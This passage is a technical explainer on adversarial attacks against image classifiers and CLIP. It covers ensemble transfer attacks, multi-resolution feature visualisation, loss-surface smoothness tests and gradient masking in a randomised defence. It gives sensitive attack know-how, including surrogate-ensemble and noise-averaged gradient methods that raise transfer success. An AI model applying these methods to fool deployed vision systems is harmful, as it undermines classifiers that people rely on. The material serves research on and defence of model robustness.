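The formula cannot hold near 100% success. Suppose success is 20% with one surrogate and 80% with 64, a gain of 10 percentage points per doubling. The formula then gives 100% at 256 surrogates and 110% at 512. The study's untargeted attacks used a reduced perturbation budget of 2/255 because success would otherwise have reached 100% and levelled off.

An S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100% would fit about as well as a straight line. Between 20% and 80%, a standard logistic curve stays within two percentage points of a straight line, while the fitted lines typically miss by five or six, based on their reported errors averaged for each target class. With that much scatter, seven group sizes aren't enough to distinguish the two shapes, even though the shapes predict very different results at 500 surrogates.

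The study also proves that the image found with T surrogates approaches the best possible image at a rate of 1/√T if the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the models under attack. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best image, so the excess loss shrinks as 1/T.

Collections of public classifiers are far from independent draws. The 64 surrogates include eight RegNets and seven VGGs, nearly all trained on the same photographs, and the models under attack were chosen to have different architectures. By the study's own account, its models don't strictly meet the assumption, and the theorem is only a sign of convergence. Zheng and colleagues make this objection in general terms. Their bound on the loss for the models under attack includes a term for how far those models differ from the surrogates. Adding surrogates of the same kind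 reduces the error from a small sample but doesn't remove this term.

The proof has another gap because it sets the gradient to zero at the best image, as if there were no budget. With a budget, the best image usually has many pixel values at their limit, where the gradient isn't zero.

Even if we accept the assumptions, the theorem gives implausible numbers. For the usual classification loss, the study's average excess is D/2T, where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. With 150,528 pixel values and 64 surrogates, this excess is 1,176, while the losses in the experiments lie roughly between 0 and 10. Bringing the excess below 1 would take more than 75,000 surrogates. The experiments are therefore far from the conditions in which the theorem would apply.

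The measured loss doesn't follow the 1/T rate either. The study describes the fall in loss as exponential, but it fits straight lines against log T, which fall by a fixed amount each time T doubles. The table compares the two shapes for a made-up loss that starts at 8.

| Surrogates | Loss falling as 1/T towards 2 | Loss falling by 1 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 5 |
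| 64 | 2.1 | 2 |

At the 1/T rate, nearly 90% of the improvement from 1 to 64 surrogates comes by the eighth, so going from 8 to 64 would hardly be worth the extra compute. With the logarithmic trend, half of the improvement comes after the eighth. That trend is a useful description of the tested range, but no theory explains it yet.

The trend is also harder to interpret because the Common Weakness attack updates the image for each model in turn within every step. With 64 surrogates, 40 steps contain 2,560 small updates instead of the 40 made with one surrogate, so larger groups also get a longer search. The longer search probably isn't the main reason for the gain, since Dong and colleagues found that extra steps on one surrogate don't improve transfer and can reduce it, but the experiment doesn't rule it out.

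### When gradients cancel

With plain averaging, adding models can make the search stall. The *Scaling Laws* study ran MI-FGSM on 1 to 30 surrogates and measured the average gradient after ten steps. This gradient shrank towards zero as models were added, which the study calls gradient conflict. The proposed explanation is that the gradients of ordinary networks point in roughly random directions, so they cancel.

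Averaging gradients over more models shrinks their random differences but keeps any part they share. In the example with a cosine of 0.04, the length of the average gradient falls from 1 with one model to 0.23 with 64, and it never falls below 0.2. The average has a positive cosine with each model's gradient, so a small enough step along it still improves the score on all of them.

The models' gradients conflict more as the search goes on. Early steps make the changes that raise every model's score, leaving changes that raise some scores and lower others. If brightening a pixel raises one model's score by 3 and lowers another's by 3, the average gradient for that pixel is zero, although neither score is at a maximum. The search then stops at a compromise between the models.

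MI-FGSM moves every pixel value by α at each step, however small the gradient, because it normalises the gradient and then keeps only the signs. The direction of the step becomes less reliable when the models' gradients nearly cancel out, because a small imbalance then decides each sign, and the signs can flip from one step to the next.

The word "stall" is also too strong for the measured results, because the success of MI-FGSM kept rising with the number of surrogates, though by less than that of methods designed to reduce the conflict. Of these methods, SVRE makes the gradient vary less from model to model, and the Common Weakness attack favours images where the models' gradients agree. According to the study, the straight-line trend appears only with such methods.

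### Fewer solutions, but more general ones

The same trade-off appears in a different kind of experiment, *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023). Fort looked for a single change that could be added to many images to give each one its own chosen wrong label. With one ResNet50, such a change worked on all of about 160 images after 200 steps.

To test ensembles, Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the logits of some or all of them. Fort then used a 500-step search to try to relabel 128 images. The search relabelled fewer images when the average included more networks.

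Fort gives a rough counting argument for how many images a single change can give their intended labels on one network. With C classes, a random change has a chance of about 1/C of giving one image its intended label and (1/C)ⁿ of doing so for n images. If N different regions surround each image, the search should succeed only while N(1/C)ⁿ is at least 1, so the largest n is about log N / log C.

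The argument extends to several models. If a change had to fool each of m unrelated networks separately, it would have to meet m times as many conditions, and the largest n would fall to 1/m of its value. Fort's search only has to succeed on the averaged logits, so the real drop should be smaller.

This is consistent with the scaling study, because Fort measured success on the ensemble itself, while the scaling study measured it on models outside the search. In the table of cosines, the fourth column falls while the fifth rises. Adding models makes the search harder, but anything it finds is more likely to work on other models.

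Fort didn't test the changes on other networks, so only the first half of that statement rests on the multi-attack experiment. Because the search was limited to 500 steps, it is also unclear whether larger ensembles have fewer solutions or just need a longer search. Recording each model's score separately helps to diagnose problems. If the average is high but one model's score is low, the search has failed on that model. If all the surrogates score well but a held-out model doesn't, the surrogates are probably too similar to each other, and a more varied set would help more than a larger one.

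### Pictures made for several models

Averaging over models can also make the resulting image clearer. In the *Scaling Laws* study, the changes to the image, judged by eye, looked more like the target class as the number of surrogates grew. With all 64 surrogates and a budget of 64/255, they showed signs of fur for cats, antlers for deer and feathers for birds.

In feature visualisation, an image optimised against several models is hard to interpret. Every ImageNet classifier has an output for "bell pepper", and every CLIP model can compare an image with the caption "a bell pepper", so a search can average these scores. The resulting image shows what the models have in common, which may not be what any one of them relies on.

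Suppose one classifier has learned to recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark in its training photographs. A visualisation made for that classifier alone may contain the watermark. If its score is averaged with those of nine classifiers that do not respond to the watermark, the watermark counts for a tenth as much and will probably disappear. The picture will then look more like a horse but no longer show the flaw. Someone checking a particular model should therefore begin with pictures made for that model and use the ensemble's picture for comparison.

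Single neurons are harder to optimise across models, because channel 40 in one network has nothing to do with channel 40 in another, so there is no obvious score to average. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this problem by learning one long list of concepts for three vision models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier. Their sparse autoencoder rewrites each network's activations as a combination of a few concepts from that list.

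Each training step converts the final-layer activations of one of the three models, chosen at random, into the shared concepts. It then reconstructs the activations of all three models from those concepts and adds up the errors. A concept computed from DinoV2's activations therefore has to help predict SigLIP's activations for the same photograph. This pushes each numbered concept towards the same meaning in every model.

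Concept k can then be the target for any of the models. In what Thasarathan and colleagues call coordinated activation maximisation, the search solves a separate problem for each model i:

maximise over x: Z_k⁽ⁱ⁾(x) − λR(x)

Z_k⁽ⁱ⁾ is the strength of concept k in model i, and R penalises unnatural images. The image search uses MACO, which holds the Fourier magnitudes fixed. It produces one picture per model for each concept, such as curves, an animal's haunch or the faces in a crowd.

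Making separate pictures avoids the watermark problem, because differences between the models stay visible instead of averaging out. But training biases the shared list towards concepts that all three models have. If only DinoV2 represents a feature, the system can't recover it from the other two models' activations. Thasarathan and colleagues report evidence that DinoV2 has features the others lack, and a shared list is poorly suited to finding them.

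The pictures may differ because each model has its own learned conversion into concepts, and one conversion may fit less well than another. Before attributing a difference to the models, it would help to check which real photographs activate concept k most strongly in each of them. If those photographs show the same thing in all three models but the pictures differ, the difference may come from the image search.

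## Two complete recipes and what each part contributed

Researchers usually combine these remedies. Direct Ascent Synthesis, which Fort and Whitaker published in 2025, uses all four with CLIP to make a picture that matches a caption. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) used the same four to make pictures with ordinary photo classifiers. That paper mainly proposes a defence against adversarial examples and presents the pictures as a by-product.

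### Direct Ascent Synthesis, step by step

The search adjusts a set of components, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224 pixels:

1. Enlarge the components to a common size, add them up and squash the sum into the range from 0 to 1.
2. Put the result on a canvas of 336 by 336 pixels.
3. Make 32 copies. Each is a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, up to 56 pixels off centre in each direction, with its own pixel noise of standard deviation 0.2.
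4. Pass every copy through three CLIP models and compute the cosine similarity with the caption.
5. Add up the gradients and take a plain gradient step on every component, at a learning rate of 0.2.
6. Repeat for 100 steps.

The squashing function is the hyperbolic tangent. With P_r for the component of size r and U_r for its enlargement, as before, the picture is

x = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r U_r P_r)

If every component is zero, the picture is mid-grey. Pixel values can't leave the valid range, so the search doesn't need to clip them. But pixels change more slowly as they approach black or white, because the chain rule multiplies the gradient by 2x(1 − x) and the same factor applies again when the step changes the pixel. For the same gradient, a pixel at 0.9 changes about 8 times more slowly than a mid-grey one, and a pixel at 0.99 about 640 times more slowly.

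The canvas is 336 pixels wide (224 + 2 × 56). Each crop can take any of 113 offsets along each axis, which gives 12,769 possible crops. Only the middle 112 by 112 pixels, a ninth of the canvas, appear in every crop.

In their formula, Fort and Whitaker resize the components to 224 pixels, so some step must enlarge the picture by half to fill the canvas. If the largest component holds 224 by 224 values, its finest stripes repeat every two pixels before this enlargement and every three after it. The models would then never receive a full-strength one-pixel checkerboard, so the parameterisation would rule out some of the finest noise as well as change the path of the search.

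The whole search takes 100 × 32 × 3 = 9,600 image passes, each forward and backward. A plain search with one model and one copy would take 100. Using 8 copies instead of 32 would reduce the total to 2,400 passes but double the random error in each gradient.

### The classifier recipe

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used seven classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They minimised the usual classification loss for a chosen class.

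| Setting | Fort and Whitaker | Fort and Lakshminarayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A caption | An ImageNet class |
| Models | 3 CLIP models | 7 classifiers |
| Components | 1×1 to 224×224 | 1×1 to 224×224 |
| Largest shift | 56 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Steps | 100 | 50 |
| Learning rate | 0.2 | 0.005, falling along a cosine curve |
| Image passes | 9,600 | 350 for each copy used per step |

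A class label gives much less information about a picture than a caption does, but people could still recognise the classes. Two commercial AI models also named the right class in all eight pictures that Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried.

They could also blend two classes by setting target probabilities of p for "geyser" and 1 − p for "lakeside". The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, so it is zero once the two match. One setting produced a geyser behind trees at the edge of a lake.

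The same paper has a CLIP recipe with 300 steps at a rate of 0.005. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started it from a painting of Isaac Newton and aimed for "Albert Einstein", the search mainly changed the face.

### What the differences suggest about tuning

The two recipes divide the work differently. For a pattern fixed to the model's pixel grid, the averaging formula for shifts gives these results:

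| Pattern repeats every | Size left with shifts up to 5 pixels | Size left with shifts up to 56 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 22% | Under 1% |
| 32 pixels | 82% | 9% |

Small shifts therefore leave most of a 32-pixel lattice in place. Some CLIP models cut the image into 32-pixel patches and could produce such a lattice, so larger shifts make sense for them.

The classifier recipe relies more on noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 pushes a mid-grey pixel outside the valid range about 40% of the time, compared with 1% at 0.2. A detail of the same contrast has to cover nine times as many pixels to stand out as well as it would at 0.2, which favours large shapes.

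Kaur and colleagues used a noise level of 0.5, but on a network trained with noisy images, so it is surprising that 0.6 worked on ordinary classifiers. The seven models and the coarse components may have made up for poor gradients, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan didn't test lower noise in the same search. The recipe's success shows that its settings work well enough together, but not that each one is near its best value.

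The learning rate is the hardest setting to carry over, because the two recipes maximise different scores and the 2025 one adds the squashing function. It also depends on whether the code sums or averages the gradients. With 32 copies and three models, the sum is 96 times the mean, so a rate of 0.2 on the sum corresponds to about 19 on the mean. It therefore helps to check which one the code computes before copying a rate.

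Picture size also changes the effect of the other settings. If a picture is twice as wide and twice as tall, a 56-pixel shift moves an object half as far relative to the frame. The object also covers four times as many pixels, so noise of the same strength hides it half as well.

### Two ablations, judged by eye

An ablation compares versions of a method with and without some of its parts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan show one for their CLIP recipe, using the prompt "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed". They added the parts one after another:

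| Parts in the search | Result, as they describe it |
|---|---|
| One full-size component | Complete noise |
| Adding pixel noise | A hint of structure in a noisy pattern |
| Adding shifts as well | Recognisable shapes of Cambridge buildings |
| Adding all resolutions as well | A fully interpretable picture |

That evidence is only one prompt and four pictures, with no measurements. It is still useful because it shows that buildings appeared before the search used several resolutions.

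Fort and Whitaker compare three pictures, but add the shifts, noise and extra models in the same step. They write that shifts and noise are necessary along with the multiple resolutions, while extra models help only marginally. Supporting the second claim would require a picture made with shifts and noise but only one model, which the comparison doesn't include.

Extra models may help less when generating a picture for a caption than they did in the experiments of Dong, Liao and colleagues. Adding surrogates more than doubled transfer there, but those attacks had to fit a small perturbation budget, and they counted as successful when they fooled another model. A picture for a caption can change every pixel freely, and averaging over shifts and noise has already removed many patterns that exploit a single model.

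### Why adding parts in sequence can't separate them

Suppose we measure how often people recognise the finished pictures. The percentages below are invented. Both cases would produce the same sequence of percentages as we add parts.

| Parts in the search | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Noise and shifts | 40% | 40% |
| All resolutions | 85% | 5% |
| All three parts | 90% | 90% |

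In both cases, adding the resolutions last raises recognition by 50 percentage points. In case A, the resolutions alone would do nearly as well, so noise and shifts are almost unnecessary, whereas in case B the resolutions alone achieve very little. The sequence skips the third row, the only one that differs between the two cases.

The interaction measures this as the gain from the resolutions when noise and shifts are present, minus the gain when they are absent. For case A it is (90 − 40) − (85 − 0) = −35, so the parts can partly replace each other. For case B it is (90 − 40) − (5 − 0) = +45, so they depend on each other. Fort and Whitaker's first claim amounts to saying that the interaction is positive.

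A factorial test would run every combination. Noise, shifts, resolutions and extra models can each be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions. The cumulative ablation covers four of the eight versions that use a fixed set of models. To be fair, the full test should also:

- use the same captions and random starts in every version
- allow each version 9,600 image passes, so that a search with one model gets 96 copies per step instead of 32
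- tune the learning rate separately for each version, because the resolutions greatly increase the size of a step in the coarse patterns
- have people identify the pictures without knowing which version produced them.

With 50 captions and three random starts, this makes 2,400 pictures and takes about 23 million image passes, before tuning. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took roughly a minute to make a CLIP adversarial example on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, the pictures would take about 40 hours.

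The test could also show why the resolutions help. If two versions differ only in their resolutions, share the same canvas and can produce the same images, the averaged score J is the same function of the picture in both. If the multi-resolution pictures score higher, the parameterisation has helped the search reach a higher J. If they look better but score lower, the search has ended at a more natural picture than maximising J alone would produce.

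An ablation needs many captions because a part may help one target and harm another. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) gives an example from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. Adding noise during the search improved some feature visualisations and made others worse, so the method turns noise on or off for each feature. An ablation on only one of these features could have suggested either that noise helps or that it harms. Stronger transformations turned one feature's muddy, crowd-like texture into a cable-like structure that also appeared in the training data.

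### Evidence from later searches

Other searches with CLIP suggest that several resolutions aren't necessary. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) starts from random noise and maximises the image's similarity to a caption while applying random geometric changes, colour changes and pixel noise. It also adds penalties on the image. The reasoning behind the random changes is that altered copies of a picture that matches a caption should match it too.

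*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes a similar search that uses 32 copies per step, altered with colour changes, shifts and blanked-out regions. The description mentions no multi-resolution components. After 1,000 steps with Adam, even an ordinary CLIP model produced interpretable pictures. CLIP models trained to resist adversarial examples produced better ones, with much less fine-grained noise.

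This agrees with the Cambridge picture that showed buildings without the extra resolutions. But the search took 32,000 image passes, more than three times as many as Direct Ascent Synthesis, and it used a different optimiser. The resolutions may mainly save steps and remove the remaining fine noise.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) has tested the recipe on new models most thoroughly so far. Fort is one of its four authors, so it isn't an independent replication. It tests whether the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that takes both text and images, represent the word "Jupiter" and a picture of Jupiter in similar ways.

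First they recorded the layer's response to the word and subtracted the average response to 100 other words. They then searched for an image whose response in that layer pointed in the direction of the difference. Their version has 23 components, from 8 by 8 to 448 by 448 pixels, instead of one for nearly every size. It takes 600 steps with 8 copies and one model, or 4,800 image passes. They write that their noise of 0.1 follows the original method, but Fort and Whitaker's setting was 0.2.

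They made pictures for more than 100 concepts in seven layers and asked GPT-5, which had no part in the search, to name the concept in each. They told it the category, as in "What animal is in the image?". For pictures made from the first layer, it recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70% of the seasons, though guessing among four seasons would be right 25% of the time. It almost never recognised famous people or nationalities. Without the category, it reliably recognised only animals, at about 45% in the first layer.

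These results show that the recipe can work with one model and far fewer components, which fits the claim that extra models add little. They don't show which of the remaining parts matter, because Wybitul and colleagues always used shifts, noise and several resolutions together. The team also gave more weight to image patches that were near the centre or already resembled the target. Replacing this weighting with a plain average reduced recognition of first-layer animals from over 50% to 35% and made the pictures more diffuse, so some of the success comes from a part that neither original recipe had.

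GPT-5 also recognised many pictures that people would struggle with. Others contained words describing the concept, which GPT-5 could read. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many.

There is also a modified version of the original code, *CLIP-Direct-Ascent-Synthesis* by zer0int, which can visualise single neurons, but it comes without measurements.

### A natural spectrum from an unnatural gradient

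Fort and Whitaker report that the power (squared amplitude) in their pictures falls with frequency f as 1/f², as it does in photographs. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also describe their spectrum as natural in the text, but in the plot's caption they call it "very white-noise-like". White noise has equal power at all frequencies, so the two descriptions can't both be right. The caption's wording is probably a mistake, since they go on to contrast these images with noise-like attacks in the same caption.

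A natural spectrum may sound like evidence that the model knows what pictures look like, but the parameterisation can produce it from static. Suppose the gradient is white noise and the search uses every size from 1 to R. A component needs at least 2f pixels across to hold f waves, and by the earlier derivation a component of size r multiplies the step by about (R/r)². Adding up the components that can hold the wave gives

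Σ (R/r)², from r = 2f to R ≈ R²(1/(2f) − 1/R)

For all but the finest waves, this is roughly proportional to 1/f, so the power is roughly proportional to 1/f². A search driven only by noise would therefore produce a cloud-like image with nearly the same spectrum as a photograph.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also observed that the values in a component of size r fall roughly as 1/r. Static would produce the same pattern, because each value in that component sums the gradients from (R/r)² pixels, and a sum of that many independent random numbers typically grows as the square root of their count, R/r.

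Neither observation counts against the method, because a real picture can have the same spectrum. But the spectrum leaves out the phases, so whether a person or model can identify the object in the picture is better evidence of content than the spectrum's slope.

### When a model fails whatever the settings

Fort and Whitaker say their method doesn't work with some CLIP models, and they don't know why. The quality of their pictures is therefore evidence only about the models that worked, and anyone running a factorial test should choose the models before seeing any results.

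Wybitul and colleagues saw a similar failure in Gemma, where recognition fell to almost zero in layers 15 and 20. This did not happen in the middle layers of another model, InternVL 3 8B. They compared Gemma's responses to the words "apple" and "orange" with its responses to 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. From about layer 15 to layer 22, the responses to both words were closer to those for white noise than to those for the photographs, which may help explain the failure.

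In those layers, noise scores higher than a photograph of a real apple, so better optimisation is unlikely to help. The same comparison is a quick test for a CLIP model that fails. If real photographs score well above white noise, the search settings are still worth adjusting.

### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Static over the whole picture | Add shifts and moderate noise, then several resolutions |
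| A regular lattice | Use shifts at least as wide as the lattice's period |
| Speckle, and two gradient estimates at the same image disagree | Use more copies per step |
| A muddy texture with no clear object | Use stronger transformations |
| Large shapes but no detail | Reduce the noise or run the search for longer |
| Fine noise that builds up late in a long run | Blur the image occasionally; *Hypersolid* does so every 50 steps |
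| Average colour that swings back and forth | Take smaller steps in the coarsest components |
| Several copies of the same object | Keep the crops near the centre or give central patches more weight |
| Success on the search models only | Add models of different kinds |
| Failure on one model at every setting | Compare its scores for real photographs and white noise, then change the layer or the model |

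## Testing whether the loss surface becomes smoother

To test whether a remedy has smoothed the loss surface, we have to measure how the loss or its gradient varies as the image changes. Better pictures and higher transfer rates aren't sufficient evidence, because the remedy may have lowered the scores of noisy solutions or led the search somewhere else on the same surface.

A test of random remedies, such as random shifts or pixel noise, must also distinguish the expected loss surface, averaged over all possible draws, from the sampled surface the search computes from a few draws.

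### Four tests and what they can miss

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional slice | The loss on a grid of images that differ along two chosen directions | Roughness in other directions, or finer than the grid |
| Gradient agreement | The cosine between the gradients at two nearby images | Whether a disagreement comes from the surface or from the random draws |
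| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | The fastest change in the gradient at one image | Sudden changes a short distance away |
| Spread over restarts | How much the final score varies between random starts | Runs that all fail in the same way |

A slice plots the loss at x + αd₁ + βd₂ for two directions d₁ and d₂. A colour photograph 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has 3,072 pixel values, so the plot covers only two of 3,072 directions. If the surface has a curvature of 1,000 along one direction and none along the others, the curvature along a random direction averages only about 0.33. A coarse grid can also hide roughness. The ripple in the earlier bowl example repeats every 0.126, so a plot with one point every 0.126 would sample the ripple at the same height each time and show a smooth bowl.

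Gradient agreement covers all directions at once, but randomness complicates it. Suppose the gradient from one altered copy of the image has a stable part and a random part, and the squared length of the random part is v times that of the stable part. If we average m copies, two separate estimates at the same image have a cosine of about

1 / (1 + v/m)

Using more copies raises the agreement between gradient estimates at nearby images, even when the expected surface stays the same. To correct for this, we can measure the cosine between two estimates at the same image, then between estimates at two nearby images. Dividing the second cosine by the first removes most of the sampling error. If the values are 0.36 and 0.32, the cosine between the expected gradients is about 0.89.

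The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives. For a 224 by 224 image it has more than 22 billion entries, but we can find its largest eigenvalue without writing it out:

1. Choose a random direction v of length 1.
2. Compute how the gradient changes along it, [∇s(x + hv) − ∇s(x − hv)] / 2h, for a small distance h.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat until v settles. The length of the change in step 2 is then the size of the eigenvalue.

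Many convolutional networks use only convolutions, max-pooling and ReLU units, which keep positive values and set negative ones to zero. Each logit of such a network is piecewise linear, so its exact Hessian is zero inside every linear region, however sharply the gradient jumps at the boundaries. Someone who relies on exact second derivatives may therefore conclude that a very rugged surface is smooth. It is safer to use finite differences with a step h about as long as the search's own steps. Log-probabilities do have some curvature because of the softmax, but it fades as the model becomes confident, which can also look like smoothness.

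Restarting the search from different points tests the outcome more directly. On the original ripple example, searches with small steps from random starts between −5 and 5 can end at a loss anywhere from about 0 to about 12. After averaging over noise, they all end near the centre, at nearly the same loss. But the spread is also small when gradients vanish and no run makes progress, so it helps to compare the final scores with that of a known good solution. If the objective is random, every final image should be scored on the same large set of random draws, or chance differences in scoring will add to the spread.

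### Oscillating gradients and transfer

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that fast local oscillation in a surrogate's gradient harms transfer. They reasoned that two accurate networks should agree on the broad shape of the loss, while the oscillation is specific to each network. They therefore averaged the surrogate's gradient over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise, usually with a standard deviation of 15 on a 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.06 on a 0 to 1 scale.

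The first experiment compared the surrogate's gradient with the target's on 5,000 photographs, using two pairs of networks, VGG-13 with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 with VGG-13. Averaging the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of each photograph raised its cosine similarity with the target's gradient, and the similarity rose steadily with the number of copies.

That rise is evidence of a better estimate, not of a smoother surface, because the expected surface depends on the strength of the noise and is the same for 10 copies as for 1,000. Testing smoothness would require measuring how fast the surrogate's own gradient changes as the image changes, which Wu and colleagues did not do.

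A slice of the loss surface tests their claim more directly. For one photograph, they split the gradient of ResNet-34 into its average over 1,000 noisy copies and the part of the plain gradient at right angles to that average. A small step in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small step along the average also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large step along the remainder did not. So, at least for this photograph, averaging removed the part of the gradient that failed to transfer.

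The transfer tests are much larger. Wu and colleagues gave both attacks 100 gradients per image and limited the perturbation to 15/255. The plain attack took 100 small steps, while the noisy one took 5 larger steps with 20 noisy copies per step. Over 20 pairs of networks, the average success rate was 47% for the plain attack and 72% for the noisy one.

The two attacks also differ in the number and size of their steps, which could explain the gain. A separate experiment with the same budget helps to rule this out, because it ran the plain attack with five of the larger steps:

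| Attack | DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 plain steps | 59% | 16% |
| 100 plain steps | 62% | 24% |
| 5 steps, 20 noisy copies each | 82% | 49% |

Five steps of the plain attack did worse than 100, so the noisy attack didn't do better because of its shorter run. The photographs came from separate random samples, but each sample had 5,000 photographs and the differences are large.

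The table also shows that transfer is far from symmetric. Wu and colleagues point out that similar decision boundaries can't explain this, since similarity is the same in both directions. The cosine between two plain gradients is also symmetric, so it can't explain the difference either. Oscillation might, because each surrogate has its own amount of it. But after averaging, a gap of 33 percentage points remained between the two directions, so if oscillation is the cause, averaging with this much noise removed only part of the oscillation.

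Averaging hardly helped when the surrogate was LeNet, a small network with 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. One-step transfer from LeNet to ResNet-20 stayed at 29%, whereas transfer from ResNet-20 to a DenseNet rose from 72% to 90%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LeNet's low accuracy, which probably gives it a different decision boundary from the others. Alternatively, such a small network may have little oscillation to remove. Measuring gradient agreement on LeNet would help to decide between these explanations.

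Results were also best at a particular noise level, about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161, as smoothing predicts. However, the images made with noise also survived rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than those made without it. Noise may therefore help by selecting images that tolerate disturbance, meaning flat maxima, rather than by smoothing the loss surface.

### Gradient agreement under other augmentations

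Yun and colleagues combined a proof about noise with a measurement of gradients. The proof for noise with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 gives the limit quoted earlier on how fast the averaged gradient can change. Their version for other noise levels divides by σ² where it should divide by σ. A slope is measured in loss per unit of pixel value and its rate of change in loss per unit squared, so only one division by σ is possible. For noise of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale, the error makes their limit 15 times too low.

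The paper then extends the proof to noise with any smooth density. The condition, as printed, takes the absolute value of the integral of the density's slope. That integral is zero for any smooth density that falls to zero at the edges, so the theorem would imply that every averaged gradient is constant. Putting the absolute value inside the integral fixes the argument.

Even with these corrections, the theorem covers only noise that the search adds to the pixels. Yun and colleagues tried 46 ways of altering an image, and most do something else, such as blanking out rectangles or mixing in other photographs. They say they can't confirm that all 46 meet the theorem's conditions.

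Converting an image to grey with fixed weights involves no randomness, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to help. Yet adding grey copies to an attack that already used resizing, darker copies and a blurred gradient raised average transfer from 82% to 87%. Sharpening the copies instead of greying them lowered it from 82% to 80%.

To test the smoothing explanation, they measured the cosine between the gradients at successive steps of each attack, with Inception v3 as the surrogate. Attacks with higher cosines tended to transfer better. Their two best combinations of augmentations had higher cosines than every other attack except one that added Gaussian noise. One combination has six augmentations, counting the resizing, darker copies and blurred gradient as one, and the other has 33.

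These attacks used very different numbers of copies per step. The last column below gives the cosine that two estimates would have even if the image didn't move. It uses the formula for sampling error and assumes, for illustration, that v = 9 for every attack.

| Attack | Copies per step | Cosine with v = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, darker copies and blurred gradient | 5 | 0.36 |
| The same with greyscale | 10 | 0.53 |
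| Best combination of 6 | 30 | 0.77 |
| VMI-DST, an earlier attack | 105 | 0.92 |
| Best combination of 33 | 165 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise with the first attack | 165 | 0.95 |

Sampling error alone could therefore produce much of the measured trend, but not all of it, because the combination of six had a higher cosine than VMI-DST with less than a third as many copies. One of the other attacks took 100 shorter steps where the rest took 10, so its successive images were closer together, which also tends to raise the cosine.

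Further results suggest that steadier gradients aren't the main reason these images transfer. Using only 30 of the 165 copies, chosen at random, left transfer roughly unchanged, and adding copies to the older attacks barely improved them. The Gaussian attack had the highest cosine but transferred slightly less well than the combination of six. Yun and colleagues conclude that factors other than smoothness may be involved.

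Altering an image too much can also make an attack transfer less well. The successful attacks applied most augmentations to separate copies of the image. When Yun and colleagues applied the augmentations one after another to the same copy, average transfer fell from 89% to 26%. Inception v3 recognised only 21% of photographs altered this way, compared with 82% when the augmentations were separate. Too much pixel noise causes the same problem.

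### A defence built from the same parts

Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust only because its gradients don't lead to the adversarial examples that exist. Wu and colleagues suspected a mild form of it in ordinary networks. The masking was more severe in a defence that puts noise, shifts and several resolutions into the classifier instead of the search.

This is the defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in the paper that also contains the classifier recipe. It handles a 32-pixel photograph as follows:

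1. Make copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide and enlarge them all to the same size.
2. Give each copy its own pixel noise, a shift of up to 3 pixels and small random changes in contrast and colour.
3. Stack the four copies and pass them through a ResNet152 together.
4. Make a separate prediction from each of several layers of the network and combine the predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

The last step relies on the finding that an attack on the final layer leaves most earlier layers still recognising the original object. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, for an attack budget of 8/255. A single model reached 53% on CIFAR-10 and 46% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Three such models combined reached 72% and 48%.

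The evaluation used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, in its version for randomised models. The same results table lists lower figures for the three-model version, 69% and 37% after the last attack in the set. Randomness is a likely reason for the difference, since an image that fools the model under one draw of noise and shifts can get the right label under another.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan gave two reasons to believe the robustness was real. First, attacks starting from a plain grey image produced recognisable apples and dinosaurs, and they proposed that a model whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will usually be robust. Second, they tested CrossMax on a model with some adversarial training. Replacing the last part of the CrossMax rule with a plain average reduced robust accuracy from 58% to 39%, and they would have expected a larger drop if CrossMax were masking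 gradients. But they attacked each version directly, so the test doesn't show whether the attack on the CrossMax version missed adversarial examples that exist.

### Spikes from fresh randomness

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, plotted slices of the defended model's loss. One direction pointed towards an adversarial example and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. They drew the same slice in three ways:

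| Treatment of the randomness | Appearance of the surface |
|---|---|
| New draw at every point | Very spiky, with many local minima |
| Same draw at every point | Much smoother, though with one significant local minimum |
| Average over several draws at every point | Smoother overall, with small spikes left |

In the first plot, neighbouring points differ in their noise and shifts as well as their position, so most of the spikes come from differences between random draws rather than from the shape of a single loss surface. The second plot removes these differences, and the third reduces them.

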